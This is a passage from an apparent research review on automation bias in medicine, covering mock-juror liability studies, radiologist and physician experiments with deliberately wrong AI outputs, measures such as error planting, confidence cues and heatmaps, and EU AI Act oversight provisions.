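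In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. About 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care after the single read, compared with 53% after the double read, according to accounts published after Penn State announced the study. Even with only about 140 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

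The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Participants apparently gave more weight to the radiologist's effort in reading the scan twice than to the missed bleed, although one could argue that still missing it with the AI's flag in view makes the mistake worse. If courts do the same, doctors who fear liability could look again and record having done so, instead of simply obeying or ignoring the tool. Bettelheim points out that they may not have the time.

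The study does not show whether a double read would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. That case is more relevant to uncritical acceptance. A doctor who accepts a wrong "normal" label has not ignored a warning, and jurors might not ask how many times the doctor looked.

### From a questionnaire to a lawsuit

Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, while real jurors see the scans, hear opposing experts, and argue with each other. According to 2 Minute Medicine, participants in the *NEJM AI* study had fewer details than a real jury would. At trial, an expert might explain that radiologists routinely dismiss such flags, or that this particular bleed was easy to see, and either point could matter more to jurors than the AI.

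Individual answers are also hard to convert into a chance of losing. In the earlier CT example, overriding a flag raised that chance from 30% to 60%, which doubled the expected legal cost. In the *NEJM AI* study, the share of participants who sided with the patient rose proportionally less, by about 29% for the brain bleed and 21% for the cancer. But a group decision can magnify a difference between individuals. If 12 people voted independently and each had a 56.3% chance of siding with the patient, a majority would do so in about 56% of trials. If each had a 72.9% chance, a majority would do so in about 92%. Real juries discuss the case and usually need more than a bare majority, so these figures only illustrate how misleading the individual percentages could be.

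Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' views still matter because both sides negotiate a settlement with the likely verdict in mind. That seems right for the size of settlements, but it explains little about whether an injured patient finds a lawyer or learns that a tool disagreed with the doctor.

More importantly, all these experiments start with an injured patient. A doctor has to decide before any injury occurs, when the legal risk also depends on how likely an injury is, as in the CT example.

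Suppose a doctor thinks the tool's recommended treatment would harm 10 in 100 patients and the alternative would harm 4. If harm occurs, the doctor has a 30% chance of being found liable after following the tool and a 60% chance after overriding it. The overall chance of being found liable is then 10% × 30%, or 3%, for following the tool and 4% × 60%, or 2.4%, for overriding it. Overriding is safer for both the doctor and the patient, even though jurors are twice as likely to find the doctor liable when harm follows an override.

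If the alternative would harm 6 in 100 patients, the legal risk of overriding the tool rises to 3.6%, and following it becomes safer for the doctor even though the alternative is still better for the patient. With these figures, fear of liability leads to the wrong choice only when the alternative would harm between 5 and 10 patients in 100. The juror penalty gives doctors little reason to follow a tool when they are confident it is badly wrong. It matters most for close decisions, where doctors are probably also least sure of being right.

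Following a flag on a scan is different because it usually means only ordering another test, which is easy to defend. The *NEJM AI* experiment did not include a case in which a radiologist followed a false flag and the patient was harmed as a result, so it justifies a fear of ignoring flags more than a general fear of overriding tools.

### Does a record of disagreement change radiologists' decisions?

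If radiologists follow AI flags out of fear of liability, they should follow more of them when a lawyer could later learn that they disagreed. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing this by varying what happened to the AI's results afterwards.

Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. In each session, the radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing a different AI program each time, but the researchers had made up all the results. The results were right for 78 X-rays and wrong for 12. Eight of the wrong results were "abnormal" for a healthy patient, and four were "normal" for a patient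 with cancer.

The experimenter told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be kept, and in another that they would be deleted. The order of these two sessions varied between radiologists. In the final session, the results would be kept and the AI also drew a box around any suspicious region. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had guessed part of the study's purpose and had not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting. The table shows how often the other five made the wrong decision on the 12 X-rays.

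| Session | Needless CT recommended, AI wrongly said "abnormal" | Cancer not followed up, AI wrongly said "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept, suspicious region boxed | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The radiologists recommended significantly more needless scans when the results would be kept than when they would be deleted (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that a doctor is legally safer agreeing with an AI whose output is on record.

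The difference is small in absolute terms. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions per session, so 5.5 percentage points means about two more needless scans. For missed cancers, 6.3 points means about one more in 20 decisions. These counts are approximate because the percentages come from a statistical model, but one radiologist being unusually cautious that day could have produced much of the gap.

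Wrong results from the AI made the radiologists' decisions much worse even when they expected those results to be deleted. Compared with reading alone, they recommended needless scans 34.6 percentage points more often when the results would be kept and 29.1 points more often when they would be deleted. Missed cancers rose by 30.3 and 24 points, respectively. About four-fifths of the effect remained without a record of the AI's opinion, so these radiologists deferred to the AI mostly for other reasons.

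Fear of liability also predicts a difference that the experiment is too small to detect. A radiologist who ignores an "abnormal" result risks facing it in court, but one who ignores a "normal" result and orders a scan risks very little. Keeping the results should therefore increase needless scans much more than missed cancers. The two increases were almost the same size. Only the increase in needless scans was statistically significant, but each session included just 20 decisions on missed cancers, so this is little evidence that the effects differ.

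A record could also influence people for reasons unrelated to the law. The researchers told the radiologists that the department's vice chair of research would help compare their performance with their colleagues'. Someone might hesitate to disagree with an AI in writing for fear of looking foolish in front of a senior colleague. This could also happen in a hospital, and protection from lawsuits would not prevent it.

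The session with boxes gives another reason for caution about the effect of keeping the AI's results. The results were kept in that session too, yet the radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers than in the "kept" session without boxes (p = 0.04). They also recommended fewer needless scans, though that difference was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on suspicious X-rays and left more for the "normal" ones. But the box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity may have helped. No session combined boxes with deleted results.

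Bernstein and colleagues' most important caveat is that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would sue them over a mistake. They think that this and other artificial features probably made the effects smaller than they would be in practice. A real threat of being sued could well make radiologists more reluctant to disagree with the tool on the record. It could also make them search the X-ray more carefully, because missing a cancer would have real consequences too.

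Hospitals could provide a better test. *Radiologist burnout* mentions that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. Researchers could compare how often radiologists overrule the same tool before and after a hospital starts keeping the tool's findings, and have other specialists establish which overrides were correct. If fear of liability matters much, radiologists should order more scans after false flags once the findings are kept, even when their own reading of the image has not changed.

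### Needless scans as self-protection

Bernstein's experiment is also the most direct evidence here on whether AI leads to defensive follow-up tests, since an unnecessary CT scan is a typical one. It shows clearly that false flags lead to needless scans, but it gives only weak evidence that radiologists order them to protect themselves, because most of the increase did not depend on the record.

Without any AI, the radiologists also recommended scans for about half of the eight healthy patients. Some of that may have been ordinary caution about ambiguous X-rays, particularly since the researchers had told them all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow and then sees "abnormal" on the screen may order a scan because they now think cancer is more likely, not out of fear.

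Defensive habits can also make clinicians check more. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), two physicians described a defensive practice of consulting doctors in other specialties before prescribing a drug. If a tool had recommended the drug, the consultation might well catch an error.

### What clinicians say about liability

Surveys show that many doctors worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, the third most common. In a European Society of Radiology survey, 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

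Radiologists have particular reason to worry about missed findings. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in radiology cases from 2010 to 2025 was $344,197. These claims reflect the risks of reading images in general. They explain why radiologists might be sensitive to a new legal risk, but they do not show that AI has created one.

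*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports that physicians interviewed were wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI's recommendation. One raised the case of a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk when the doctor, after talking to the patient, might disagree, a worry that favours accepting the flag. But another thought that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if a patient died, which favours the opposite decision.

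All ten physicians quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* worried about relying on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. One also worried that a record of either accepting or rejecting a recommendation might count against them later.

Clinicians may sometimes think it safest not to use a tool at all. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about an imaginary tool that recommended drugs and doses. The physicians could see uses for it, but said that uncertainty about their liability would lead them to avoid its outputs. Doing so would keep them from accepting its errors, but also from benefiting from its correct advice. The 2025 paper appears to draw on some of the same interviews, so the two are not independent evidence.

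Clinicians can also be afraid to disagree with a tool for reasons other than the law. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians tried AI support for emergencies that required quick action. A surgical resident said they might be afraid to go against the AI because they assumed it had learned from the best standard of care, although they did not know how accurate it was. This fear reflects a junior doctor's respect for apparent expertise, and it would probably persist even if the law protected every override from lawsuits. Twelve participants in the study ignored the AI's recommendations.

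Radiologists who use a tool every day may trust it much less than jurors do. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that flags brain bleeds. About half said they trusted it when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

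This makes ordinary overtrust an unlikely problem for most of them, if their answers reflect what they do. But a radiologist who fears liability may still follow a flag without trusting it. A third of the survey's respondents agreed that the extra time they spent reviewing false alarms outweighed the software's benefits, which suggests that they were checking the flags and resenting the work.

### More liability can mean less use or more

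The physicians who would avoid a tool and the mock jurors who punish disagreement with it seem to suggest that liability has opposite effects on AI use. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) offers a theoretical model in which both effects can occur, depending on the level of liability. At an intermediate level, physicians are mainly concerned about their own liability and use AI less than would be best for patients. At a high level, they use it too much, because liability also gives the AI company a reason to invest in accuracy, which makes physicians more willing to rely on its product.

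In this model, doctors overuse the tool because it is better, not because they doubt an output but are afraid to reject it. This is closer to the effect of a good track record than to the fear of liability that the mock-juror studies would justify. The model is based on reasoning about how companies and physicians would respond to incentives, so it cannot establish where real hospitals fall on its scale. But it suggests that a survey could correctly find that liability discourages AI use in one country and encourages it in another.

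Cases now reaching British authorities may influence doctors' fears more than any experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. The General Medical Council, which can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise, has received referrals about doctors who misused AI. For many doctors, losing their licence would be worse than losing a lawsuit that their insurer pays for. Because the referrals concern misuse of AI rather than refusal to follow it, doctors who hear about them may become more afraid of accepting an output than of overriding one.

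## Measures tested to make clinicians check more

Fear of blame is a crude way to get clinicians to check, because it also makes them favour whichever answer is easier to defend. Researchers have tried more direct measures, which should act on the terms of the rule p × h × L > c. Training and warnings should correct a clinician's idea of p, the chance that the output is wrong. Explanations and better displays should raise h, the chance that a check reveals the error, or lower c, the burden of checking.

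Extra scrutiny can also do harm. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and doctors accept everything it gives them. A new warning makes them reject four of the ten wrong outputs, but also six of the right ones. Even if they correct all four wrong outputs, they make 12 mistakes instead of 10. A fair test therefore has to count rejections of both right and wrong outputs.

### Letting users see the tool fail

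The Berlin laboratory that ran the space-capsule experiments had already tried to prevent complacency through training. In a 2008 study, it exposed some participants to rare failures of the automated aid while they were learning to use it. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more than the others did, but still not completely.

A companion experiment suggests that such failures make people more careful only about the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the aid failed to report faults to some of them, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses later watched the alarm function more closely and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more than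 the others did, and they made no fewer commission errors. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit on these last two measures.

Clinicians notice a tool's false alarms more easily than its misses, so they may learn from everyday use to doubt its flags but keep trusting its "normal" labels. A hospital's training session for the emergency doctor's X-ray tool should therefore include films on which the tool missed something.

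Nobody has shown how long the effect of seeing a machine fail lasts in a hospital. In the laboratory's later experiment, students who had seen one early failure regained their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses. At the pace of the South Korean radiologists, 20 chest X-rays take less than five minutes, so a clinician could regain full trust early in a shift. The students did not check significantly less as the session went on, but the experiment did not test whether the habit of checking would survive months of correct outputs.

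Hospitals could remind clinicians that the machine can be wrong by regularly planting errors among its outputs and telling them the correct answer straight away. Medical researchers have mainly used planted errors to count how many wrong outputs clinicians accept. In an invented example, a radiologist sees 1,000 "normal" labels a month, five of them wrong. The hospital adds ten old X-rays with known cancers and false "normal" labels. The radiologist would need a few minutes to read them, and no patient would be waiting for the result.

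If the radiologist catches six of the ten, the hospital can also estimate how many real errors the radiologist would catch, but only very roughly, since someone who catches 60% in the long run could easily catch four or eight of any ten. The planted films also triple the number of wrong labels the radiologist sees, which could lead to more checking than the tool's real error rate warrants. If the planted films look older or come from a different machine, the radiologist may learn to recognise them.

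### Teaching doctors about AI

Courses on AI are easier to organise than planting errors. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure how far physicians follow a language model's mistakes. All the participants had completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The results appeared in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises the trial for doctors.

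Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

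| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the loss in the cases with errors. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, an average difference of 14 points across all six cases means a difference of about 28 points on the three with errors. The physicians also had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time does not obviously explain the loss.

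Bad AI advice still misled some physicians who had taken the course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It also had no group working without AI. It compared results under good and bad advice, and some of the physicians would have got the same cases wrong alone. Still, 20 hours is enough time for 600 two-minute checks, and a hospital would want better evidence before spending that time on a course instead.

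General knowledge about AI may not help much, because doctors still have to recognise which answers are wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students became more accurate overall when they used AI, with 65 improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change. The students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Asking doctors whether a tool has swayed them would therefore do little to find the errors.

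### Marking the outputs most likely to be wrong

A more specific warning worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

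The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The team posted the trial as a preprint in June 2026. The interval runs from a trivial benefit to a large one. Because the physicians saw all the cues together, the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

The traffic light is the more promising part because the chance of error varies from case to case, and the light helps a doctor choose which cases to check when there isn't time to check them all. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the light turns red for 70 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the right ones. If a check reveals 80% of errors, a doctor who checks the 160 red cases will catch 56 errors, compared with about 13 from checking 160 cases at random.

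The 840 green cases still contain 30 errors, and a doctor who trusts the light will stop looking for them. The light also has a track record, so everything that makes people complacent about the first tool could make them complacent about the light.

The trial may also have overstated how well the light works. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so three independent models had a good chance of detecting them. Language models trained on similar texts may make many of the same mistakes, and all three would then rate the wrong answer as correct. A better test would use errors that the first model made on its own, as the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues did.

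A tool can also show how uncertain its recommendations are. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 22 of 23 health professionals considered it important to know this. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's probabilities, and its uncertain predictions still made their readings worse. Clinicians evidently also need to know what to do with an uncertain prediction.

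Local error rates would correct p for the tool as a whole. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write one line whenever they and the AI disagree, so that after a year they know where it fails in their department. Each note takes a few seconds, but the notes cannot reveal errors that everybody accepted. To find those, someone has to reread a random sample of accepted outputs. If a careful second reader finds no errors in 300 "normal" films, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At two minutes per film, this takes ten hours, which a department could divide among its staff but a single doctor could hardly manage.

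### Judging the case before seeing the output

A clinician who records a judgement before seeing the machine's output has looked at the evidence at least once. This should help most with omission errors, because the AI's marks cannot narrow a search of the whole mammogram that the reader has already finished. Pesapane calls this order of reading "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer".

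His own team's experiment gives this recommendation little support, since the radiologists deferred to wrong AI advice about as often when they read the images first as when they saw the advice first. The comparison may even make reading first look better than it is, because the count for seeing the advice first can include errors the radiologists would have made without AI, while the count for reading first includes only cases in which they abandoned a correct reading.

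Trials with language models have not found a large difference between the two orders either. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they received its view as a first or a second opinion. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the two groups scored 85% and 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. Deferring to an AI this accurate usually gives the right answer, so these scores do not show which order leads clinicians to catch more of its mistakes.

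The nephrology trial did look at changed answers, and clinicians who received the AI's suggestions rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so they left many of its correct answers unused. The paper suggests that GPT-5's fixed suggestions, which clinicians could not discuss with the model, may have encouraged deliberate use. More resistance to the advice of a model this accurate would probably have done harm in these difficult kidney cases.

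Reading the X-ray before seeing the AI result also takes time. If it took the South Korean radiologists an extra 2.3 seconds per X-ray, it would cancel the 38 minutes per 1,000 X-rays that they saved by seeing clean AI results. Recording the first judgement with a three-second click would add another 50 minutes. A hospital could avoid much of this extra time by requiring a first judgement only where a miss would be serious. The mock-jury study of double reading suggests that a recorded first reading may also help radiologists in court if they disagreed with a flag.

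### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation should let a clinician check an AI's output without redoing the whole assessment. For example, if a heatmap shows that the AI based a diagnosis of pneumonia on the patient's shoulder, the clinician can reject the diagnosis within seconds.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested image-based explanations of AI predictions with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw the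 explanations. Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| Model | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, which could be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). At the upper end of that interval, they would have recovered almost two-thirds of the loss, so the experiment does not prove that they were worthless. But they should have been unusually helpful here because, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

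AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They may have taken a highlighted bone as a sign that the AI had detected something subtle, rather than as an error.

The mammography experiment by Pesapane's team was much more encouraging. Six radiologists read 200 examinations once alone, once with AI ratings, and once with the same kind of ratings plus heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the ratings by one BI-RADS category. AuntMinnieEurope reports how many of the wrong ratings misled the radiologists.

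| When the radiologist saw the AI rating | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the images | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After reading the images | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The least experienced radiologists benefited most. With heatmaps, the share they followed of the wrong ratings they saw first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The radiologists also got 90.1% of the unaltered cases right with AI and heatmaps, up from 86.2% alone, so they were not simply rejecting every AI rating.

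The benefit was probably smaller than it looks. The heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same examinations for the third time. The adjusted analysis also gave a smaller effect than the raw counts. In that analysis, the odds of following a wrong rating seen first fell to 0.56 times their earlier level, which would reduce the rate from 36.1% to about 24%.

The artificial errors may matter most. If the researchers changed only the rating and kept the model's original heatmap, the two would sometimes have contradicted each other. A radiologist might see a high suspicion rating next to a heatmap that showed nothing convincing. Radiologists would get no such clue from a model's natural mistakes, because the same mistake would produce both the rating and the heatmap. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the biased model itself produced the explanations, and they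 helped much less.

Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which areas a model used but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. His team's figures do not show this effect on average, but two other studies offer some support for the concern. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors. Wysocki and colleagues found that explanations reduced automation bias in some respects but led a significant set of participants to rely on the model too much.

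Wysocki and colleagues' cases also show a limit that better graphics cannot remove. Their tool, CORONET, recommends whether to admit a cancer patient with COVID-19, based on the likely severity of the infection. One invented patient needed admission because the rapid breakdown of his tumour after chemotherapy had caused kidney trouble. CORONET does not account for such emergencies, so it could wrongly recommend sending him home. Its explanation ranked the features that had contributed to the score, but this danger was not among them, so a doctor had to notice the omission.

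Explanations may add little when the prediction is already on the screen. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment where 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, but the difference between the two AI conditions was not significant. These averages include both right and wrong predictions, so they could hide a benefit from heatmaps when the AI was wrong. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

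### Making the evidence easier to reach

A display can also make checking quicker by showing the evidence instead of the tool's reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to verify. If the difficulty of verifying causes the deference, a hospital could reduce deference by showing the relevant facts next to the output.

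For the patient who asked about ibuprofen, the screen could show her latest kidney result beside the drafted reply, which would cut the check from a minute to perhaps three seconds. That would divide c in the rule by 20, and so would also divide by 20 the error rate above which a doctor has reason to check. If that threshold had been 1 wrong draft in 100, it would fall to 1 in 2,000.

However, the software has to choose which facts to show. If the same model writes the draft and selects the evidence, it may leave out the kidney result for the same reason it recommended ibuprofen. The cited passages in the dermatology study suggest that this selection can matter a great deal. A fixed rule, such as always showing kidney function beside any message about painkillers, would avoid that problem, but only for dangers someone has thought of in advance.

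Marking the relevant spot on an image is another way to save time, and radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session where Bernstein and colleagues outlined suspicious regions. An outline makes a flag quicker to check, but not a "normal" label, because the clinician still has to search the whole image.

### Staffing, breaks and case limits

None of the experiments described here changed staffing, breaks or the number of cases and then counted how many wrong outputs clinicians accepted, so the evidence for these measures is indirect. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation monitored automation well when it was their only task, which suggests that clinicians would check better without competing work. But interruptions did not significantly increase errors among the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study.

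The evidence on breaks is weaker still. Swedish nurses' ratings of calls did not change after a break as decision fatigue would predict, and the sleepless students in the capsule checked more. Rest before a night shift may well prevent clinicians' own mistakes, which is a good reason to provide it, but these studies give little reason to assume that it will also make them question a tool.

Case limits are expensive. Suppose a radiologist has 400 minutes to read 200 films, or two minutes for each. A limit of 160 films would free 80 minutes, enough for 40 more two-minute searches, but the hospital would need a quarter more radiologists to read the same number of films. Since random searches find few errors, a limit would probably work better combined with a way to mark risky cases.

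### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

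These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The later date covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, as medical devices generally do.

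Knowing that a machine can fail is unlikely, on its own, to make clinicians check much more. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students who had been warned to check still missed most of the dangerous drugs when the alerts were wrong. Bahner and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found that hearing about failures did less to prevent omission errors than experiencing failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

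That conclusion is probably too pessimistic if it means that no training can reduce the problem, because experiencing failures reduced it in the laboratory. A warning may also be a necessary first step, since an explanation is little use to someone who doesn't know what it might reveal.

Article 14's requirement that people can understand a system's limits could do more to make clinicians check outputs than its requirement about awareness, if regulators interpret it strictly. A manufacturer could meet it with a paragraph in the manual, or with an on-screen warning to the emergency doctor that the tool often misses lesions behind the heart. Article 14 does not specify how many wrong outputs a person must catch for oversight to count as effective. A regulator could ask manufacturers to plant errors and measure how many of them clinicians catch under the time limits they face at work.

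Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A course may make doctors aware of automation bias, but a hospital that allows them ten seconds per X-ray would have trouble arguing that it had given them the support to counteract it.
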